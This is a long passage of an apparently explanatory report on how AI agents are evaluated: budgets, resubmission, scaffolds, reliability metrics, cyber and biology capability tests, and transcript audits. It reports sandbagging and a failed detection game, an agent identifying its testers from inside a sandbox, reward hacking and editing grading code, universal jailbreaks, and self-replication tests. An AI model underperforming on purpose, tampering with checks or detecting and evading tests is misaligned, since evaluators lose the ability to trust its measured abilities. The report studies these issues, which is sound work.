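Even when many failed runs hit the token limit, the limit may not be why they failed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Government testers from several countries ran two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on two collections of hacking exercises. On the harder one, Cybench, Model E hit its limit in about 81% of its failed runs, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens left its success rate almost unchanged at about 10%. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

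Model E seems to have used some of the remaining tokens to repeat itself. The testers found nearly identical consecutive passages of reasoning in 55.3% of its runs, compared with 3.6% of Model F's. In one run, Model E announced on turn 71 that it was giving up, but it didn't stop and announced it again on turn 72. Model F often used a tool for giving up, so it hit the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs. The extra tokens were of almost no use to Model E, and Model F seldom needed them. Someone who counted only the cut-offs would wrongly conclude that Model E needed a larger budget.

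Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may respond differently, and at least one did on the same benchmark. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. They also had it search security logs to answer 31 questions about past attacks on a company. Raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 on these questions increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Whether a larger budget helps therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

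In these experiments the testers imposed the budget from outside, but in *Agent in a Bottle* keeping to the budget is part of the task. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as documents to classify as written by a person or by an AI model. The budget of 5 million tokens was far too small for the model to read every item, so the agent had to build a tool that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained classifier. Ten models each did three tasks twice. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those ended without the required output file.

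The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, but still told the agents the budget. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs had scored clearly below what the same model scored when handling items one at a time. When the new runs replaced the original 21, that number fell to 47.

That count doesn't show how large some of the improvements were. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written documents rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800. On another task, judging whether a product matches a shopper's search, Sol still reached only about half its item-by-item score.

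Some of the improvement may be luck. The researchers repeated only runs that had hit the limit, many of which had gone badly, and such runs would tend to go better on a second try even with the limit in place. Repeating the same 21 runs with the limit would have shown how much of the improvement was luck. The original results still apply to a user who can use only 5 million tokens.

### Submitting again, with and without an oracle

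In the UK experiment, later submissions raised the success rate on all five main benchmarks. The table gives the increase from the first submission to the point where further submissions added nothing.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
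| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

These gains can't be added to those from larger budgets, because each extra submission also uses more tokens. The benefit of oracle feedback was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the published figures imply that the models got about 24% of the questions right with their first submission. They submitted a correct answer at some point in about 33% of runs without feedback and about 50% of runs with the oracle. An agent that has settled on a wrong answer has little reason to abandon it unless feedback tells it the answer is wrong, and 98% of the runs without feedback ended in repeated answers. Reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions on this benchmark, compared with three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

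An oracle also lets an agent find an answer by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but an agent may still be able to guess answers with only a few plausible values, such as small whole numbers.

How much of this gain a user could obtain depends on whether they can check the agent's answers. The researchers consider oracle feedback most realistic where a check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. Someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer can't tell the agent when its answer is wrong.

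### Credit for an answer the agent abandoned

Even the figures without feedback are higher than the success rate a user would get. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong answer. The 33% on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a kind of pass@k within a single run. A user would have to know which submission to keep to get that rate.

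When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept a correct solution once they had one. That result can apply only to scoring the last submission, since scoring the first would lose the 12.7 points in the table. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

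Judging an agent by its last submission may also understate how well it would do in ordinary use. After every answer, right or wrong, the standard message invited the agent to try a different approach. Few users would keep sending that message once the agent had solved their problem.

HealthBench has a further complication. GPT-4o-mini graded its answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low. That is true of an average over all submissions, but the researchers kept the highest score in each run, which favours submissions that the grader overrated. If several submissions are equally good and the grader's errors are independent, the best recorded score will be too high by an average of

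$$0.85 \times 0.24 \approx 0.20$$

with three submissions, and by about 0.37 with ten. The real effect is probably smaller, because a grader tends to make similar errors on similar answers. The same noise could also make a model seem to abandon a good answer, since a submission that follows an overrated one will usually score lower even if it's just as good.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can spend them all on one long run (serial scaling) or divide them among several independent runs (parallel scaling). In a simple model, the choice makes no difference. Suppose an agent working on a task has the same small chance of finding the solution with each token it uses, at a rate $\lambda$. One run with budget $B$ succeeds with probability $1-e^{-\lambda B}$. If the tester splits the budget among $k$ runs, the probability that at least one succeeds is

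$$1-\left(e^{-\lambda B/k}\right)^k = 1-e^{-\lambda B},$$

which is the same.

Splitting a budget of $B$ tokens across $k$ runs helps if the agent's chances fall as a run goes on, for example because it keeps pursuing a wrong idea that a fresh start would avoid. Splitting hurts if every run has to begin with groundwork, such as reading through a program. If the groundwork takes $d$ tokens, a single run has $B-d$ tokens left for finding the solution, while $k$ runs have a total of $B-kd$.

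The results fit this account. The next table compares one run given the whole budget with ten runs given a tenth each, and shows the total budget at which the ten short runs began to do better.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Short runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
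| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Agents lose little by starting again on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, because they use no tools and have no files to explore. The other three benchmarks require agents to work in an environment, where ten short runs are worthwhile only if the total budget is very large.

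The two big differences arise partly because ten runs could use more tokens in total than one. A single run on these benchmarks usually ended in repeated answers long before it had used its budget, whereas each of the ten runs could spend tokens until it reached the same point. Grading noise probably also adds to the HealthBench figure. All the figures in the table combine runs with and without oracle feedback.

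Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although 12 tasks is a small sample for comparing individual models.

### The scaffold matters as much as the budget

McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold throughout. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept the tasks fixed and varied the scaffold. He ran five models on the two easier levels of GAIA, three times per question, with three scaffolds:

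- a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
- a scaffold that writes a plan first and then carries it out
- a scaffold with three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor does the work and a rater reviews it.

At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a technical fault at Anthropic, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the difference between the model's best and worst scaffold is 14 points. Counting these runs penalises the scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause, but excluding them may remove some of the harder questions.

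Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1 this was true of the three Anthropic models once he excluded the faulty runs, but at Level 2 the strongest of them, Opus, had the largest difference in scores between scaffolds. GPT-5.5's scores at Level 2 varied by only 6 points, so a scaffold that helps one model may barely help another.

Agents with the structured scaffolds also recovered from failed tool calls more often. Among Level 2 runs with at least one failed call, the agent reached the correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% with a plan and 57% with three roles. But ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per run on average, compared with 6 to 9 for the others, so a ReAct run with at least one failed call may well have had several.

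The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained almost equally from the two structured scaffolds, which have the same tools and both write a plan, so the 28 points could come from the tools, the planning or both. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which many users would leave on.

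The effect of changing an agent's scaffold can depend on its budget. When Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python, their agents usually found another way to run it, such as from the command line. Success rates fell only a little, but on the easier set of exercises token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tight limit, many of those successes would have become failures, and the tester might have blamed the model rather than the missing tool.

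### Whether reliability is improving

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that newer models are more reliable on tasks they can solve. The Princeton researchers found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. The two groups tested different things and define reliability differently.

| | UK institute | Princeton University |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software, mathematics, expert questions, medicine and hacking | General-assistant tasks and airline customer service |
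| Models released over | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tasks that count towards reliability | Those the model solved in at least two runs | All tasks in the test |
| Meaning of reliability | Share of runs that succeed | Average of consistency, robustness and how well stated confidence matches results |

The UK measure is close to what the Princeton researchers call accuracy, except that it leaves out tasks the model can't solve. Suppose a new model succeeds in 50% of runs on tasks that an older one solved in 20%. The UK measure rises by 30 points, but Princeton's score for outcome consistency, which is lowest at a 50% success rate, falls from 0.36 to 0. The two groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agents. If the next model reaches 80%, both measures rise.

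On the UK measure, the estimated share of successful runs on reachable tasks of average difficulty rose between the oldest and newest models by about 10 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, 15 on TerminalBench, and 22 on both Humanity's Last Exam and the short hacking exercises. It rose by 60 points on the 12 FrontierMath tasks and hardly at all on HealthBench.

The researchers counted a task only if the model solved it at least twice, to exclude lucky successes. This rule distorts these figures, but it probably didn't create the improvement. With ten runs per task, every counted task has a measured success rate of at least 20%. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task would solve it at least twice about a quarter of the time, and in those cases its measured rate would average 23%. The rule changes almost nothing for a model with a true rate of 50%, so a real improvement from 10%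 to 50% would look like one from 23% to 50%.

The rule makes every model look more dependable than it would to a user who doesn't know in advance which tasks it can solve. Newer models also solve harder tasks, so the measure covers a different set of tasks for each model. The researchers adjusted for difficulty in their statistical model. They repeated their analysis of token use on only the tasks that every model could solve, but they don't describe doing the same for reliability.

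The UK experiment's budgets and scoring rules also made success easier. Agents had far more tokens than usual and could submit repeatedly, with oracle feedback in at least half the runs. One correct submission was enough to pass, whereas in Princeton's airline tasks an agent fails if it makes the right booking and then changes it.

The UK results are good evidence that newer models succeed more often on work that models could already do sometimes, at least when a program can check the work and the agent has plenty of time. Bi and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models supports the same conclusion and doesn't use the two-solve rule. The results don't contradict the Princeton finding, because they don't compare the growth of reliability with that of accuracy. To make that comparison, testers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks, accept one submission per run, and report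 how often each model repeats a success.

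## Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could complete a harmful task or help a person do so. If the model can't, its developer can cite that as a reason it is safe to release. If it can, the developer has to show that safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, will prevent misuse. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for "inability" arguments, which explain why a system lacks the skills for a cyberattack.

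Showing that a model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it can. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may have causes other than a lack of ability.

### When one success is enough

For an attacker who can keep trying, the relevant figure is pass@k. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

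$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 83\%.$$

The chance that all five succeed, which is what matters for work such as issuing refunds, is only 0.2%.

The 83% assumes that a failure costs the attacker nothing. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker shut out for good with probability $d$. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is then

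$$p\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}, \qquad q=(1-p)(1-d).$$

With $p=30\%$ and $d=50\%$, an agent allowed up to five attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding, and further attempts add almost nothing. If the defenders catch every failure, the chance stays at 30%.

Computing costs are a weaker obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time at $85 per attempt would cost about $280 per success, while one that succeeded 1% of the time at $1.19 would cost about $120. An attacker who can fail a hundred times without being noticed can therefore spend less by using the cheaper, less reliable agent.

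Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of all networks and never on the rest. Its average is again 30%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds on a single randomly chosen network is only 49%. If each attempt targets a different randomly chosen network, the chance is still 83%. The simple formula is therefore more accurate for a criminal who will take any victim than for a spy who is after one particular company.

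### When every stage has to work

Some harms depend on a series of stages, any of which can spoil the result. Feedback at each stage can make success much more likely. Suppose a laboratory procedure has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The novice completes the procedure 3% of the time. If mistakes show immediately and the novice can try each stage up to three times, the chance of getting each stage right rises to 87.5% and the chance of completing the procedure rises to 51%. If mistakes show only at the end, the novice has to repeat the whole procedure, and three attempts produce at least one success only 9% of the time.

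A good average over many tasks can hide a stage that the model can't do. In the self-replication tests run by the UK's AISI, models try parts of the work of copying themselves across the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

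A network attack combines both patterns. Every necessary step within an attempt has to work, but the attacker needs only one complete attempt.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known test of a complete attack is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers that Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

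Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing 3 of 10 runs in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed 6 of 10. This checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

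Ten runs leave a lot of room for chance. For three successes in ten, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate $p_L$ at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{10-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{10}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{10-i}=0.025.$$

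The solutions are about 7% and 65%.

| Model on The Last Ones | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap widely. If both checkpoints had the same success rate of 45%, their combined average, they would still differ by at least three successes in about 26% of such comparisons. The result on The Last Ones therefore doesn't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be, particularly since it also completed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5's result has also changed from AISI's earlier count of 2 in 10, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but the change is tiny relative to the uncertainty.

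The chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is just as uncertain. It would be about 29% if the success rate were 7%, and over 99% if the rate were 65%. The best single estimate also depends on the method. For three successes in ten runs, the unbiased estimator of pass@5 gives 92%, while the simple formula gives 83%.

### What no successes can show

When an agent never succeeds, the only question is how high its success rate might still be. At a success rate of $p$, $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

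$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five runs, $p_{\max}$ is 45%. An attacker whose agent succeeded at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in five attempts. For ten runs, $p_{\max}$ is 26%. This is lower than the 31% in the previous table because the intervals there use a cut-off of 2.5% at each end.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
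|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.7% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

At $85 per run, 299 runs of one model on one simulated network would cost about $25,000. AISI gave four of the older models only five runs each at the full budget of 100 million tokens. Five failures alone can't rule out a success rate of 45%, though these models usually completed so few steps that it's hard to believe they were often close to finishing.

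### Credit for steps completed

Counting completed steps measures progress even before any model finishes. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished, so scoring only completed runs would rate it the same as a model that failed at the first step.

But an agent that completes half the steps on average may finish the task much less than half the time. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a 22% chance of finishing. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9% of the time at that rate. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

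The April results for Mythos Preview fit the same pattern. The model averaged 22 steps over ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the three runs it finished. Perhaps an obstacle beyond the halfway point stopped most runs, and a run that got past it usually reached the end.

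AISI cautions that testers can't tell from the step counts why a run stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan together. Steps after the obstacle also go untested. The first Mythos checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A tester could start some runs beyond the obstacle and see how far the model gets from there.

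Tests of safeguards count partial success differently. When Seah and colleagues asked agents to commit simulated fraud, an agent passed only if it refused outright. Carrying out part of the fraud and completing it both counted as failures. This scoring suits a test of whether a model will take part in fraud, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that can complete the fraud from one that gets stuck after the first email.

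### What makes a capable model score low

A refusal normally counts as a failure, although it doesn't show whether the model has the skill to complete the task. Kassianik and colleagues ran models three times on each of Cybench's 39 challenges and ended an attempt at the first refusal. Claude Fable 5 refused every time, before using any tools, and scored 0%. The following counts are calculated from the published rates for three versions of GPT-5.6.

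| Model | Solved | Refused | Other failures | Solved, as a share of attempts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 100% |

Luna has the best score and Sol by far the worst, but Sol solved all 11 challenges that it didn't refuse. Those challenges may have been easier or less openly harmful than the rest, so 100% isn't a fair estimate of what Sol could do without its safeguards. Still, the raw scores reflect how often these models refuse more than how well they hack.

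Testers who want to measure a model's ability have to prevent its refusals or work around them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, AISI retried them a few times. AISI has routinely tested closed models with the developers' cyber classifiers (programs that block harmful requests) switched off. Testers need a separate test to measure whether an ordinary user could get past these protections.

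A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would invalidate the calculation in the previous table, which assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would for an attacker. Running more trials would not help, because a model that fails deliberately can do so 299 times as easily as five. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team had trained some models to underperform, and the other could not reliably identify them.

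To detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, testers can check whether it fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, or whether its scores jump after brief training on a few correct solutions. A model that convincingly imitated a weaker one would not show the first sign. Sandbagging casts doubt only on failures, because a model that has completed an attack clearly has the ability to do so.

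A model has to recognise a test if it is to fail only when someone is testing it. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. This shows that an agent can discover who is testing it, but not that it will perform worse as a result.

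Some testers tell the agent that its task is a simulation. *Synthetic APTs*, a 2026 study of AI-run attacks, does this and instructs the agent to act as if the task were real. This may well reduce refusals, which helps in measuring ability, but it also makes the agent's willingness to attack weak evidence of what it would do to a real hospital.

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason for low scores. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so the limit, not a lack of skill, had caused its earlier failures. On The Last Ones, too, the models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens.

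A claim that a model can't do a task can also become outdated before the model's name changes. The two Mythos checkpoints had the same name, yet only the second completed Cooling Tower. If a developer tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one, the model people use may be more capable than the one tested.

### What makes a simulated attack too easy

The Last Ones contains weaknesses planted for the agent to find. The agent starts inside the network, which nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In April 2026 AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Some agents also pass by cheating, which inflates their scores.

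By July, the test had little room left to measure further improvement. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both came close to completing all the steps.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and no planted route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, and AISI expected no public model to complete the simulation in 2026.

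Two models finished the simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports AISI's December 2026 results in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and a technical fault cut another short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones months earlier, failed every run.

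The success rate on this network is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra, by the same method as for zero successes. The results are therefore evidence of reliability as well as capability, but only on this network. The results also depended on feedback. AISI told the agents only what to achieve, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

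The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. That was the fastest of the 12 runs and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run might matter to an attacker with time for several attempts, but the median is more useful to a security team that wants to know how long it usually has to notice an intruder.

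The conditions favoured the agents. A configuration error let them reach internal systems directly instead of working their way towards them, although they still had no passwords. Automated security software was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

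AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' skill, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. But the success rate could be lower in attacks on real companies, where the configuration error would be absent and someone might be watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both statements can be true, because a criminal may need only one weak network among thousands.

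Other evidence doesn't depend on simulated networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile devices. Nobody had planted these flaws, so the result can't be due to weaknesses built into a test.

Adding a realistic defender to a simulation is difficult. One option is to use a second AI agent. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a defending agent had access to the network's monitoring tools and firewalls, and had advance notice that an attacker would soon try again. But the attacker may win such a contest only because the defending model is weak. To measure the chance of detection used in the earlier formula, a tester would want defenders like those real companies employ.

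### Questions about biology and work in a laboratory

An agent carrying out a cyberattack reads the results of its own actions, while an agent helping with laboratory work usually depends on a person to carry out each step, notice when something looks wrong and describe it accurately. Tests made up of questions don't measure how well either process works.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, states that AI systems outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. AISI also tested tasks closer to practice. Transformer reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet. This result does not show whether they could carry out the plan.

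In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

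The trial is good evidence that the AI models of the time didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference. In the trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the tasks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better, and the upper end would mean that AI doubled the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

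Small improvements at each stage can also compound when every stage has to succeed. In a procedure with five equally hard stages, a completion rate of 6.6% corresponds to a 58% chance of success at each stage. Help that raised that chance to 65% would raise the completion rate to about 12%. A trial can miss such an effect if hardly anyone finishes, so results for individual stages are also useful.

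AISI has reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (a wet lab is a laboratory for physical experiments). This is consistent with Hong's trial, in which some novices with AI also succeeded. The trial measured whether they succeeded more often than novices without AI. It used models from mid-2025, so its result can't support an inability claim for a model released in late 2026.

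### From a test result to a threshold

Developers' safety frameworks define levels of dangerous capability and require certain protections for a model that reaches one. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI's December 2025 definition of High for hacking. A model reaches High if it can develop a working attack on well-defended systems through a flaw unknown to the software's makers, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy operations against companies or industry.

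The Critical level requires a model to do more of the work alone. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches this level if it can, on its own, find unknown flaws and develop working attacks across hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level instruction.

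Neither wording requires a particular success rate, so a model that did this in 3 of 10 attempts would qualify just as one that did it in 12 of 12 would. That is sensible for a harm that needs only one success. But somebody still has to judge whether a network without human defenders counts as hardened. OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical didn't depend on that judgment, because OpenAI made it before AISI published its results for Zero Energy.

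A developer can assume that a model is dangerous instead of having to prove that it lacks dangerous capabilities. In December 2025, OpenAI said that it was planning for each new model as though it would reach the High capability level. This avoids the risk of treating a capable model as safe because a weak test underestimated it. However, a harmless model may get unnecessary restrictions, which can also hinder people who use it to defend their systems.

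Once a model has crossed a threshold, the decision to release it depends on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the release required stronger protections against misuse for hacking. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI describes repeated attempts to get past these protections, as well as training that makes the model more cautious with users flagged as high-risk.

Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, can use it again and again. DSIT reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but AISI still found one for every system it tested.

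Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't rely on safeguards in the same way, because users can remove them. The case for releasing such a model has to rest mainly on what it can't do. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that open models will match Astra during 2027. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability and expects its scores to understate it slightly.

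## Audits of transcripts, graders and test environments

A pass shows only that the grader accepted the agent's result. The agent may have found the answer online, or the grader may accept an empty reply. A fail may come from a broken tool or a wrong answer key. Repeated runs seldom expose these problems, so auditors look for them by reading transcripts, testing the grader and checking the test environment.

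### How an audit works

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's score isn't credible without an analysis of the transcripts, and set out a procedure for doing one. The auditor first decides what the audit is for, because this determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can discard false alarms by hand, so the search should miss as few cases as possible. Someone measuring how a behaviour affects the success rate has to limit both false alarms and misses. The auditor also checks that the records are complete. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all its instructions, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer.

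The auditor next writes a rubric, a procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The auditor starts with a broad question, reads some transcripts to see what makes it hard to answer, and narrows it to specific conditions. A language model can then apply the rubric to many transcripts, while people label a sample that the auditor did not use when writing it. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the model's precision (the share of its flags that people confirm) and its recall (the share of the cases people found that it also flagged).

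Finally, the auditor compares how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If an agent tries to cheat in 30% of its failed runs but never in a successful one, cheating hasn't raised its score. The auditor can also divide the success rate of runs with the behaviour by the success rate of runs without it. If the ratio is 2, an experiment would still be needed to show that the behaviour doubles the chance of success, since the behaviour may just be more common on easy tasks.

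The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, built a tool that uses AI models to search the center's old transcripts for cheating. Several models review each transcript, and CAISI combines their confidence ratings. The reviews became much more reliable when the models also received the intended solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, for example by telling a model to flag every internet search, and removing the false alarms later.

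### What makes scores too high or too low

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts and compared their findings with other testers' reports. The table lists the causes they give for scores that misstate an agent's capability.

| Score is | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Looking up the benchmark | A web agent finds the test's answers in a public repository |
| Too high | Reward hacking (passing without doing the intended task) | A coding agent copies the real fix from the project's later history |
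| Too high | Tampering with the test | An agent edits the grading code so that it reports success |
| Too low | Deliberate underperformance | A model answers science questions wrongly because it expects a penalty for doing well |
| Too low | Barriers in the environment | The agent lacks a software package that the task requires |
| Too low | Grading mistakes | The grader accepts too narrow a range of numbers |
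| Too low | Refusals that count as failures | A model abandons a hacking task that it may be able to do |

Some of these errors are large. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks caused them to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it was too strict about numerical answers. Refusals can also be hard to spot without the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes some models that refused a hacking task outright and others that stopped working on it without explanation.

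The lists contain only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show whether scores are more often too high or too low.

### Half of the airline tasks

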